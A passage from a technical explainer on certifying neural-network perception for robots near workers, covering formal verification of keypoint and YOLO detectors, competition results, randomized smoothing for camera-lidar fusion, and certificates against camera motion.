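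The acceptable keypoint errors form a polytope, a region with flat faces. Each face is one linear limit on all the errors together. A MILP optimiser then searches the zonotope for heatmaps whose highest cells would put the keypoint errors outside the polytope. If the optimiser proves that none exist, the property holds for every image in the set. If it finds one, the result is "unknown", because the network may be unable to produce that heatmap.

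With 23 heatmaps of 64 by 64 cells, this search would need about 94,000 binary variables. Many cells can never have the highest score because their highest possible score is below another cell's lowest possible score. Discarding them leaves about 50 variables on average when the added objects do not cover the aircraft, and between about 800 and 2,000 when they do.

### How many images the verifier can prove

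The network that Luo and Liu verified has 39 layers and about 657,000 parameters (the weights and offsets learned in training). The dataset's photographs measure 1920 by 1200 pixels, but the network's input is only 64 by 64. Luo and Liu chose 200 photographs and pasted in objects common at airports, including people and vehicles. The loosest tolerance allowed errors of 10 degrees about each axis, 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third. They also tested tolerances of a half, a fifth and a tenth of these values.

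The table shows the share of cases each method could prove. The "beside" columns are for one altered image with an object next to the aircraft. The "covering" columns are for four altered images, each with an object that hides part of the aircraft.

| Tolerance | Beside, joint limit | Beside, separate limits | Covering, joint limit | Covering, separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.5% | 47.5% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
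| Half | 99.0% | 0% | 46.8% | 0% |
| A fifth | 71.6% | 0% | 20.9% | 0% |
| A tenth | 10.3% | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

The joint method is clearly better, but its success rate falls sharply as the tolerance tightens. Even the strictest setting allows errors of 1 degree, 0.4 m in two directions and 2 m in the third. The percentages exclude photographs for which the network's error exceeded the tolerance even before they were altered. At the strictest setting, only 97 of the 200 remained, so the 10.3 percent represents ten photographs, or 5 percent of the original 200.

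Many of the unproved cases may still be robust. The researchers also ran 100 random images from each set through the network. At the strictest tolerance, with an object beside the aircraft, they found no violation in 88.7 percent of the cases. Random tests can miss violations, so the true share of robust cases is between 10.3 and 88.7 percent. Luo and Liu attribute the gap to the enlarged set of heatmaps, which matters more when the tolerance is stricter.

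The proofs are also slow, even on a server with two 24-core processors and eight graphics cards. At the full tolerance, the joint method took an average of 12 seconds with one object beside the aircraft and 231 seconds with four altered images in which objects hid part of it. Checking the keypoints separately took 8 and 66 seconds. For brightness changes of up to 2 levels out of 255, which hardly anyone would notice, the method proved 99.0 percent of cases at the full tolerance and 7.2 percent at a tenth of it, taking more than a minute per case.

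It is hard to say how these results would carry over to a worker. Somebody at a bench is much closer to the camera than a parked aircraft, so the same error in pixels means a smaller error in metres. But an aircraft is rigid, so its 23 keypoints all help estimate a single position and orientation, and an error in one can offset an error in another. A worker's joints move separately, and an accurate estimate of the shoulder doesn't help if the estimated hand is 30 cm from the real one. A robot would need a separate error limit for each joint, so much of the advantage of limiting the keypoint errors together would probably disappear.

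The proof also covers only the keypoints in the image, while a controller needs the aircraft's position and orientation. The researchers used a linear approximation to relate the two. At the bench, a complete proof would have to include the calculation of a point in space from two images, and account for any error in the cameras' calibration.

### When small changes make an object disappear

A keypoint proof is of little use if the detector earlier in the chain never finds the worker. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of detectors, proposes many boxes for each image and gives each a confidence score. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition problem built around a reduced YOLO network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images and produces 845 candidate boxes. The verifier must prove that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence under every permitted change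 to the image.

α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 cases. Another tool, NNV, reported 71, but one of its methods offers only probabilistic guarantees, so some of these results may not be proofs. There is another reason for caution. In an image-classification problem, NNV declared 190 properties proved, and 19 of them counted as wrong once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples.

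Even a correct proof of this kind does not cover a later step that can discard a good box around the worker. YOLO often draws several boxes around one object, so ordinary software removes the duplicates by non-maximum suppression. It keeps the most confident box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it strongly, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. A small change in the image can give a badly placed box a higher score than a good one nearby, and the software then deletes the good one. The competition problem concerns the raw output before this step, and *VerifIoU* leaves the step to future work.

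Suppression can also fail without any disturbance. If one worker stands partly behind another and their boxes overlap enough, the software may delete the second worker's box even though the network found both workers. A proof for an image of one worker does not cover this case.

In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) include suppression in their analysis. They look for a box that stays correct over the whole estimated range of network outputs and that no badly placed box can delete. An optimiser checks this exactly, but they estimate the range by running the network on random variations of the image. With 37,000 samples, the method can establish with 98 percent confidence that the object remains detected in at least 98 percent of random variations.

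The researchers applied the method to eight full-size YOLO networks and 100 photographs containing more than 520 objects, allowing each pixel to change by at most 1 or 2 levels out of 255. They then tested the results with a million random variations. Between 98.6 and 100 percent of the certified detections survived, depending on the network and the size of the change.

A 98 percent guarantee still allows the detector to miss a person in one of every 50 variations. The earlier calculation for performance level d allowed one missed frame in 1,500, on the favourable assumption that missed frames are independent. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first counts artificial variations of a single photograph and the second counts frames in use. But a detector that only just met the guarantee would fall far short of what the robot needs. Liu and colleagues also restrict their claim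 to random disturbances such as sensor noise, so it doesn't cover the worst change an attacker could choose.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The VNN-COMP results show more broadly what is possible. Kaulen and colleagues report these scores for α,β-CROWN on four of the 2025 problems. "Refuted" means that the tool found a counterexample.

| Problem | Parameters | Input values | Properties | Proved | Refuted |
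|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Classifier for small images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of parameters. VGG16 has about 200 times as many parameters as the aircraft network, but some of its properties allow only a single pixel to change. Such a small change keeps most neurons on one side of zero, so the verifier has few cases to check separately. The problem sets for the small-image classifier and the vision transformers exclude properties that a simple method could prove. The scores are therefore useful for comparing tools but don't show what share of everyday images a tool could handle.

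The Collins Aerospace problem comes closest to the input size of a working camera system. Its input is a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, which has about 1.2 million values. Both tools that scored on it refuted all six properties and proved none. A tool can refute a property by finding just one image that violates it, but a proof has to rule out every such image.

This problem probably comes from *Benchmark: Object Detection for Maritime Search and Rescue* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023), which gives verifiers a YOLO network with millions of parameters and is based on images collected for finding people in open water. If so, the competition's closest test to person detection at a realistic resolution ended with a counterexample every time.

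The competition also showed that some declared proofs are wrong. All 50 properties in its SoundnessBench problem have hidden counterexamples, yet NeuralSAT, which came second overall, declared 12 of the properties proved, and a tool called CORA declared 18 proved. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had designed the problem. The organisers also found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

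VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for July 2026 in Lisbon, so the tools may have improved since these results.

### What stands in the way of a proof for people

Luo and Liu describe formal verification of keypoint detectors as largely unexplored, and the two earlier studies they consider closest to their own both concern aircraft. In Luo and Liu's experiments, people appear only as obstructions. For object detectors, Liu and colleagues call formal verification of full-size YOLO networks infeasible in practice. They report that earlier formal tools for object detection handle only two or three convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and two or three other layers. Formally verifying a person detector or body-pose network of the size that robots use is therefore not yet feasible.

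High resolution is one reason. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for images of 640 by 640 pixels. Memory use can get this large if a verifier stores a linear formula for each neuron in terms of every input value. A layer of one million neurons then needs about 1.2 trillion coefficients, which take up about 4,900 gigabytes at four bytes each. Interval arithmetic needs only two numbers per neuron, but its ranges usually become too wide to be useful after a few layers unless the developers trained the network for it.

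Shrinking the image saves memory but loses detail. If a picture 64 pixels wide covers three metres of bench, each pixel spans 4.7 cm, so a one-pixel error uses almost all of a five-centimetre tolerance. A hand would be only two or three pixels across.

Many recent vision networks also contain attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another. These layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the image. A verifier can split a ReLU into two cases, each exactly linear, but no finite number of splits makes a product exactly linear. Linear bounds on a product can be loose. If two numbers each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on their product still allow any value from −1 to 1 when both numbers are zero. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their developers had simplified them for verification. They classified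 only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly in a ten-category task.

Faster computers and tighter bounds may overcome these obstacles, but every recorded image would still need its own proof. At the speeds that Luo and Liu measured, verifying one second of video (25 images) would take between five minutes and an hour and a half, so developers can only verify images in advance, on recordings.

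Verifying each image as it arrives would not solve the problem even if it were fast enough. The proof has to show that the estimate stays close to the wrist's true position, which a person can mark in a recorded image but which is unknown for an image the camera has just taken. A live proof could show only that small changes to the image would not move the estimate much, and that may be equally true when the network has mistaken an empty glove on the bench for the worker's hand.

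## What can be guaranteed when camera and lidar are fused?

Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size, unlike formal verification, because it uses only their outputs for many noisy copies of an input. Researchers have extended it to detectors that fuse camera and lidar readings into one output.

### How noise yields a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the basic result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They start with a classifier f that answers "person" or "nobody" for an image, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. Let p be the probability that f answers "person" for the noisy image. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f gives most often under this noise, so it answers "person" whenever p exceeds one half.

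Now suppose that a disturbance δ changes the image. If δ is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the changed image look much like those of the original, so the share of "person" answers can't fall far. To find out how far, the proof looks for the worst possible f. This is the classifier that answers "person" with probability p on the original copies but as rarely as possible on the changed ones. A classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that it divides the space of images by a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Only one direction then matters, and an ordinary bell curve gives the answer. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and ‖δ‖ is the l2 size of the disturbance, the worst classifier answers "person" on the changed copies with probability

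Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This exceeds one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius, the size of the largest input change that the certificate covers. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because a classifier with a flat boundary can have the same p and fail just beyond R.

A change of size 1.16 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift 1,000 pixels by about 9 levels out of 255. The faint haze in the earlier example has a size of 2.2, which is outside the radius, and a dirty lens can change an image far more.

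More noise increases R for a given p, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 67 percent of the photographs, and for 49 percent they could also prove that no change smaller than 0.5 would alter the correct answer. With σ = 1, it was right on 44 percent, and for 12 percent they could prove the same for changes smaller than 3.

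In practice nobody can calculate p exactly, so the software runs f on a sample of noisy copies and uses a high-confidence lower limit on p. If f outputs "person" for all 100 copies in a sample, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9 percent confidence, and R is 0.75 for σ = 0.5.

### Positions need the median

A robot needs coordinates as well as labels. In *Detection as Regression*, Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) showed that averaging a coordinate over the noisy copies gives weak guarantees, because a few extreme answers can move the average a long way. Suppose the left edge of a person's box can lie anywhere from pixel 0 to pixel 640, its average over the noisy copies is 320, and the disturbance is as large as σ. The average is then guaranteed only to stay between 102 and 538.

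They use the median instead. Under a disturbance of size ε, the median can't leave the range between two percentiles of the answers for the undisturbed image:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

When ε = σ, the bounds on the median are the 16th and 84th percentiles of the noisy answers. If those answers are normally distributed with a mean of 320 pixels and a standard deviation of 4, the median stays between 316 and 324. The guarantee now depends on the spread of the answers rather than the width of the image.

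A detector's output must also be arranged consistently before taking a median, because the detector may produce a different number of boxes, in a different order, for each noisy copy. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position or confidence, group them by label or image region, and fill gaps with infinity. If the detector misses a hard-to-see worker in more than 16 percent of the noisy copies, the 84th percentile becomes infinite and the certificate correctly fails.

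The researchers applied the method to three full-size detectors, including a version of YOLO, without retraining them. Because they smooth the final list of boxes, the guarantee includes non-maximum suppression. Their example certificates cover disturbances smaller than 0.36. A developer could smooth a wrist's coordinates in the same way and obtain a range for each.

### Why a second sensor makes it harder

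A single noise level is unlikely to suit both sensors, because camera values are brightnesses between 0 and 1, while lidar values are usually positions in metres. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 makes an image very grainy. The same noise moves a lidar point by about 25 cm along each axis, which matters little for a car but would scatter the points on a hand beyond recognition.

Physical events also change both readings together. Even an ordinary movement, such as a worker turning, changes thousands of pixels and lidar points, and the l2 size of that change can be far larger than any certified radius. No simple formula gives the new readings, so the developer has to record or simulate them. Certification is also harder because detectors are usually judged by box overlap, which depends on all the coordinates jointly, while median smoothing bounds each coordinate separately.

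Adding a second sensor does not by itself make a system robust. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 500 papers, identifies the fragility of fused perception as one of the field's overlooked problems.

### How COMMIT certifies a movement

*COMMIT*, a 2025 conference paper by Huang, Chu and colleagues, presents what they believe is the first certificate for fused detectors under physical movements. They tested it on simulated traffic, in which a car ahead of the sensor-carrying vehicle either turns by up to 30 degrees each way or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 metres away. The perturbation set contains every pair of image and point cloud (the points the lidar measures) that such a movement can produce.

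The method first smooths the detector with separate noise levels, σx for the image and σp for the point cloud, and takes the median of its confidence that a car is there. It then divides the movement into a grid, with 600 steps of 0.1 degrees for rotation and 500 steps of 1 cm for distance. At each grid position, the simulator produces an image and a point cloud, and the detector processes 1,000 noisy copies of the pair.

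The proof also has to cover positions between grid points. Let Mx be the largest l2 distance between any image in the movement and the nearest grid image, and let Mp be the same for point clouds. Dividing each distance by its noise level puts both sensors on one scale, and Pythagoras' theorem combines them. The q-th percentile of confidence at any position is then at least as high as a lower percentile at a nearby grid point:

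Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²))

For the median, q is 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(q) is zero. If Mx/σx is 0.6 and Mp/σp is 0.8, the square root is 1, and Φ(−1) is 0.16. The median confidence at every position between grid points is therefore at least the 16th percentile at some grid point. If the 16th percentile is at least 0.8 at every grid point, the detector provably reports the car with at least 0.8 confidence throughout the movement.

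Sampling lowers the bound a little further. Huang and colleagues want 95 percent confidence in the whole certificate, so they divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error among all 600 steps. With 1,000 runs per step, the 16th percentile would ordinarily be about the 159th-lowest confidence, but the software has to use roughly the 116th-lowest to stay within each step's share of the permitted error.

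For box overlap, the same percentiles give lower and upper limits on the box's position, size and angle. The software then divides the smallest possible intersection with the true box by the largest possible union. The result can be much lower than the true worst case, as with the separate area bounds for the runway detector in *VerifIoU*.

### What COMMIT proved in simulated traffic

Huang and colleagues tested five detectors in the CARLA driving simulator, with 62 scenarios for each kind of movement. All five found every car when it did not move. The table shows the percentage of scenarios with a certificate for the full movement. "Detected" means a confidence of at least 0.8, and "overlap" means an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

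| Model | Sensors | Turn of ±30°, detected | Turn of ±30°, overlap | 10–15 m, detected | 10–15 m, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | At most 93.5% | 0% | 85.5% | 0% |

The published certified detection rate for MVX-Net under rotation is 99.71 percent, which must be a mistake. A certified rate can't exceed the rate the same smoothed model achieved under attack, which was 93.5 percent, and 99.71 percent of 62 scenarios isn't a whole number.

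The best fused model beats the best single-sensor model in every column, but which fused model is best varies by column. FocalsConv has a perfect detection score for turning cars but no certified results when the distance varies. Huang and colleagues suspect that it relies too heavily on the image. CLOCs is the only one with any certified overlap over the full range. Under rotation, it has certified detection in 31 scenarios and certified overlap in 33, so as few as two scenarios may have both. For turns of up to 20 degrees, lidar alone does better than CLOCs, with certified overlap in all scenarios compared with 69.4 percent.

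SECOND's zeros for detection partly reflect the choice of confidence threshold. In the preprint of the same study, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) also report results for a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, SECOND's detection is certified in every scenario for turns of up to 25 degrees, and in 62.9 percent of scenarios for turns of up to 30 degrees. Near a robot, a lower threshold would mean more unnecessary stops but fewer missed people.

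Many of the certified overlap scores are zero because the proof is loose. The researchers tried 6,000 angles for each turning car, and MVX-Net's smoothed boxes never fell below the required overlap, yet its certified score is zero. For detection, the certified and observed scores are usually close. According to the preprint, every model's certified overlap score under rotation was zero once the required overlap (IoU) reached about 0.6.

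Smoothing raised the share of scenarios in which CLOCs withstood the attack from 3.2 to 50 percent across the full 60-degree range, but lowered it from 100 to 50 percent for turns of up to 20 degrees. Doubling the noise level to 0.5 raised certified detection over the full range from 50 to 79 percent for CLOCs, but lowered it from 75.8 to 30.7 percent for MonoCon.

### From a car ahead to a worker at the bench

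The certificates cover only one car directly ahead, in simulated scenes with images of 64 by 87 pixels. Pedestrians appear in 16 of the 62 scenarios, but only as part of the surroundings, and the certificates do not cover detecting them. The preprint also reports that the lidar model struggled when objects such as benches stood very close to the car, and the camera model struggled when objects of a similar colour were nearby. Both failures would matter indoors, where workers spend their shifts beside benches and may wear overalls the same colour as the machines.

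The proof also assumes that no two readings within a grid step differ by more than the readings at its two ends. A reflection that appears and disappears within a step would violate this assumption. Huang and colleagues call it hard to prove and support it with plots of image distances from six locations in the simulator. The plots do not include point clouds, where a laser beam that just misses the car's edge can hit a wall several metres behind it.

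For the bench, a developer could simulate a worker sliding a hand along a fixed line and certify the wrist coordinates for the whole movement. This would be an advance on proofs for single recordings. But the grid grows quickly with each additional kind of movement. Combining 600 angles with 500 distances at 1,000 runs each takes 300 million runs, or 35 days at 10 milliseconds a run. A body with 13 joints has 39 coordinates, and even ten values for each would give 10³⁹ grid points. The method is therefore practical only for movements that one or two numbers can describe.

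### If only a few pixels or points change

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) covers a different kind of disturbance, in which a limited number of elements in each reading may change by any amount. An element can be a pixel, a depth value or a lidar point. The method guarantees that the answer stays the same as long as at most r1 elements change in one reading and at most r2 in the other.

They replace the added noise with random selection. The software keeps k1 of the n1 elements from the first sensor and k2 of the n2 elements from the second, removes the rest, and asks the network for an answer. It repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. If only a few elements have changed, most selections contain none of them, and the network's answers on those selections stay the same. The probability that a selection avoids every changed element is approximately

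E = (1 − k1/n1)^r1 × (1 − k2/n2)^r2

When changes alter existing elements without adding or removing any, the certificate holds if the most common answer leads the runner-up by at least 2(1 − E). Since the lead can't exceed 1, E must be at least one half.

In one experiment, the network used a colour image and a depth image to label each pixel as free road or not. Each image had 465,750 pixels, of which the software kept 9,000 in colour and 1,000 in depth. With these settings, E falls to one half once about 30 pixels change in each image. The method could not certify more changed pixels than that with any number of repetitions, and it can certify fewer with the 100 that Wang and colleagues used. At the bench, such a guarantee would cover a few dead pixels and stray depth readings, but not a smudge or a tool in front of the worker's hand.

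The network also has to recognise things from very little information. If a hand covers 40 by 40 pixels, the same proportions would leave the network about 31 colour pixels and three or four depth values with which to locate it. Wang and colleagues trained their networks on similarly thinned inputs, but tested them on road surfaces and on emotion recognition from video and sound, not on locating people.

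Keeping fewer elements from the sensor likely to have more changes gave better guarantees than treating both sensors alike. This result could still help with sensor fusion. The guarantees also depended on the kind of change. In the emotion experiment, with ten changes allowed in each input, certified accuracy dropped to zero when existing elements could be modified. It stayed above 40 percent when elements could only be added and above 60 percent when they could only be removed. A lidar that loses points on a dark sleeve may therefore be easier to certify than one that records them in the wrong place.

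### Continuous and discrete changes together

In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that separate guarantees from Gaussian smoothing and random selection don't combine. A developer fusing camera and lidar might want to combine them because each method suits one of the sensors. Gaussian smoothing suits gradual changes, such as the change in pixel values when a lamp dims, and random selection suits all-or-nothing changes, such as whether a lidar beam returns.

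With Gaussian noise on both sensors, changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose that p, the share of correct answers under this noise, is 0.99. A change in either sensor alone is then safe up to 2.33 times its noise level. A change of twice the noise level in each sensor passes both separate checks, but their combined size is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83, which exceeds the limit of 2.33, and p could fall to 0.31.

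Their hybrid method adds Gaussian noise to the continuous input and random replacements to the discrete one, then finds the worst classifier for both together. This gives a joint guarantee that the answer holds if at most d discrete elements change and the continuous input changes by at most ε. They tested it on a filter that checks combinations of images and text for harmful content. Allowing one extra token of text (a word or part of one) reduced the average certified radius for the image only slightly, from 3.99 to 3.76. The guarantee covered about three added tokens on average and was almost useless beyond four.

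These radii look large next to 1.16 because the filter doesn't take a majority vote. It flags the input if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful. For a threshold τ, the radius without any discrete changes is

R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

A person detector could use the same idea. If it reported a person whenever at least 10 percent of noisy copies showed one, the radius for σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99 would rise from 1.16 to 1.80, but the robot would stop more often when nobody was there.

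Delattre and colleagues mention sensor fusion as a possible use but do not test it. At the bench, the guarantee would be that the system still detects the worker if the lidar loses up to d points while the image changes by at most ε. A dark sleeve could easily make the lidar lose dozens of points, so a limit like the three tokens in their experiment would be far too low. None of the three methods covers a common-cause failure that changes both readings beyond their limits.

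### What the noisy runs do to the reaction time

Certification is slow. *RRISE* (2026) cites about 110 seconds per image for the original method on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. Delattre and colleagues needed about 156 seconds per input for the image alone and 500 seconds for the hybrid certificate, using 10,000 noisy copies on a much faster H100. COMMIT needs 600,000 runs to certify one turning car, which would take 100 minutes at 10 milliseconds per run. These times are acceptable when developers check recordings in advance.

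It would be impossible while the robot is moving. The table assumes that each run takes 10 milliseconds, that the runs happen one after another, and that the person and robot approach each other at 2.6 m/s, as in the earlier example. The radius is the largest that the runs can prove at 99.9 percent confidence with σ = 0.5, when every noisy copy produces the same answer.

| Noisy runs | Certified radius | Time | Added separation distance |
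|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 1 s | 2.6 m |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 10 s | 26 m |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 100 s | 260 m |

The robot doesn't have to compute a certificate for every frame, but it must use the smoothed detector, which takes many runs per answer. With 50 runs in sequence, the separation distance in the example grows from 1.10 m to about 2.4 m. If the robot processed all 50 copies in parallel and this took only 20 milliseconds longer than a single run, the distance would grow by only 5 cm.

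Researchers are also trying to reduce the number of runs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network near each input by a linear function and speeds up certification nearly tenfold for image classifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) cuts the total from 2,000 runs to 51, of which 50 produce the answer and one produces the certificate. In exchange, it limits how often certificates are wrong on average over many inputs, not for each input, so the wrong certificates could be concentrated on one unusual posture.

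Using few runs also introduces sampling error, because the theorem describes the answer over all possible noise and the robot uses only a sample. At the edge of the certified radius, barely more than half of the noisy copies may show the worker, so a majority vote of 50 copies would miss the worker almost half the time. The developer can avoid this by certifying a larger majority. If at least 90 percent of copies must still show the worker after the disturbance, a vote of 50 fails with a probability of about 10⁻¹², well below the limit of 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per frame calculated earlier for performance level d. However, this requirement reduces the certified radius from 1.16 to 0.52.

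## Can a proof cover physical changes and the robot's own movement?

A certificate for small pixel changes does not cover a camera that has moved. Suppose somebody knocks the camera at the bench and turns it by one degree. With a focal length of 600 pixels, the picture shifts sideways by about 10 pixels. If the worker is 400 pixels tall and wears overalls much darker than the wall, about 8,400 pixels along the two sides of the body change by half the brightness range. The l2 size of that change is 46, roughly forty times the certified radius of 1.16 in the earlier smoothing example. Enlarging the perturbation set does not help, because if every pixel may change by half the brightness range, the set includes a uniformly grey image, in which no detector could find anybody.

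Yet one number, the angle, describes the whole change. The perturbation set can therefore be every image the camera could take while turning by up to one degree, even though these images are far apart in pixel distance. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, certified classifiers for ranges of rotation angles and shifts of a flat picture. They had to bound the rounding errors, because rotating a picture twice by 5 degrees does not give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by 10. COMMIT's certificates for turning and shifted cars also use physical parameters.

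Camera movement also changes the correct answer. If the camera turns by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, a worker three metres away appears about 5 cm from their true position, even if the network marks every joint perfectly. Unlike a certificate for an object's label, a certificate for a person's position must account for this error.

### Smoothing over camera positions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, replaced the noise on each pixel with random camera movements. Their smoothed classifier combines the network's answers for many pictures, each taken from a slightly different position. Let pA be the probability of the most likely label and pB that of the runner-up. For a shift of tx, ty and tz along three axes and a rotation by θ about one fixed axis, the label is guaranteed to stay the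 same if

√((θ/σθ)² + (tx/σx)² + (ty/σy)² + (tz/σz)²) < ½ × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Each σ is the amount of random movement of that kind. If pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the limit is 1.28. With σ set to 10 cm for depth and 7 degrees for roll, a 10 cm shift in depth or a 7-degree roll is within the limit on its own, but the two together come to 1.41, which exceeds it.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on 20 household objects, each on a small table in a simulated room. They certified one kind of movement at a time, using 1,000 random camera positions per test image and 99 percent confidence. The table shows their results for the larger of two networks, a ResNet-50 trained on views from a moved camera. "Certified" is the share of the 120 test images for which the label is correct and provably stays correct over the whole range of movement.

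| Camera movement | Range | Correct without movement | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards or away from the object | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 70.8% |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| Roll | ±7° | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Tilt | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Turn to the side | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 96.7% |

These ranges are large enough to matter for a camera that is knocked or carried by a robot, but the method needs pictures from every random camera position. Hu and colleagues rendered them from a dense three-dimensional scan of the whole room. At the bench, such a scan would be out of date as soon as the worker moved. They also tried smoothing on a real arm with a camera at its hand, using six objects and ten random positions per answer. Smoothing raised accuracy under small movements by at most 3.5 percentage points, and they did not compute certificates for this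 experiment.

*Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) reduced the rendering needed by adding noise to the pixels and bounding the error between sampled camera positions. It reached about 80 percent certified accuracy with 30 percent of the rendered images. One version needs only the point cloud from a single frame, which is more realistic for a changing scene.

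### Proofs without sampling

Smoothing leaves a small chance of a false certificate. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, a 2023 workshop paper, avoided this by dividing the camera's movement into small steps and computing bounds on every pixel within each step. An ordinary verifier can use these bounds as its perturbation set. The method needed less computation than smoothing, but only for small movements.

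The verification competition still uses a simplified version of this problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes images of 32 by 56 pixels and "tiny perturbation radii" for movement along one axis or rotation around another. For each pixel, the verifier receives only the lowest and highest values that occur during the movement. Because these ranges don't record how the pixels change together, the resulting set also contains impossible images, such as one whose left half comes from one end of the movement and right half from the other.

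Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, keep that connection by bounding each pixel with straight lines that depend on the camera's movement. They start from an exact formula for where each pixel's content comes from. When a camera turns sideways by ψ, the content of a pixel at an angle β from the centre of the view comes from the horizontal position

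u0 = xc + f × tan(β + ψ)

in the original picture, where f is the focal length and xc is the centre column. A second formula gives the vertical position.

To find the lines, the software samples some angles and fits one line just below the pixel's brightness and another just above it. The brightness could cross these lines between samples, so the software also computes the fastest rate at which the brightness can change. If that rate is 0.2 per degree and the samples are 0.1 degrees apart, the brightness at any angle differs from the brightness at the nearest sample by at most 0.01. The software then moves each line outwards by the most that the brightness could cross it, so the bounds also hold between samples.

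Durand and colleagues report that their method is up to 89 percent faster than earlier work and gives bounds up to 7 percent tighter. They applied it to networks from the competition and to a classifier that decides whether a runway is visible, and found weaknesses to camera movement in both.

The formula for a pure turn is valid for any scene, flat or not, because the camera's centre stays in place and no object hidden behind another comes into view. In principle, a developer could therefore certify a person detector on a recorded image of the worker against a one-degree turn of the camera mount, without modelling the worker's body. Parts of the scene that enter at the edge of the image would need separate treatment, and the size of a practical detector would still be an obstacle.

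A camera on a moving arm also produces blurred pictures. *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) represents blur, including camera shake, with adjustable parameters and adds it as a linear layer in front of the network. This method proved robustness on several standard problems where the comparison method proved nothing.

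### Rendering every possible view

Shifting the camera is harder to cover with a proof than turning it. If the camera at the bench moves 5 cm sideways, a hand one metre away shifts by 30 pixels, but a wall three metres away shifts by only 10. This exposes a strip of wall 20 pixels wide that the hand hid in the original picture. Durand and colleagues avoid this problem in their formulas by assuming that the relevant part of the scene is flat and that nothing blocks it, which suits runways, traffic signs and tabletops.

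A three-dimensional model of the scene can supply the missing strip. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, use Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as hundreds of thousands of soft coloured blobs learned from photographs. A renderer projects the blobs onto the image and blends their colours. If a_i is the opacity of blob i at a pixel, c_i its colour and d_i its distance, the pixel's colour is

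Σ_i a_i × c_i × Π_j (1 − a_j × [d_j < d_i])

where the bracket is 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 otherwise. Renderers usually sort the blobs by distance, but the order can be uncertain when the camera's position is only known within a range. Comparing the blobs in pairs avoids counting the same blob several times. The software passes the whole range of camera positions through these operations, using the same kind of linear bounds as a network verifier, and obtains a lower and an upper limit for every pixel.

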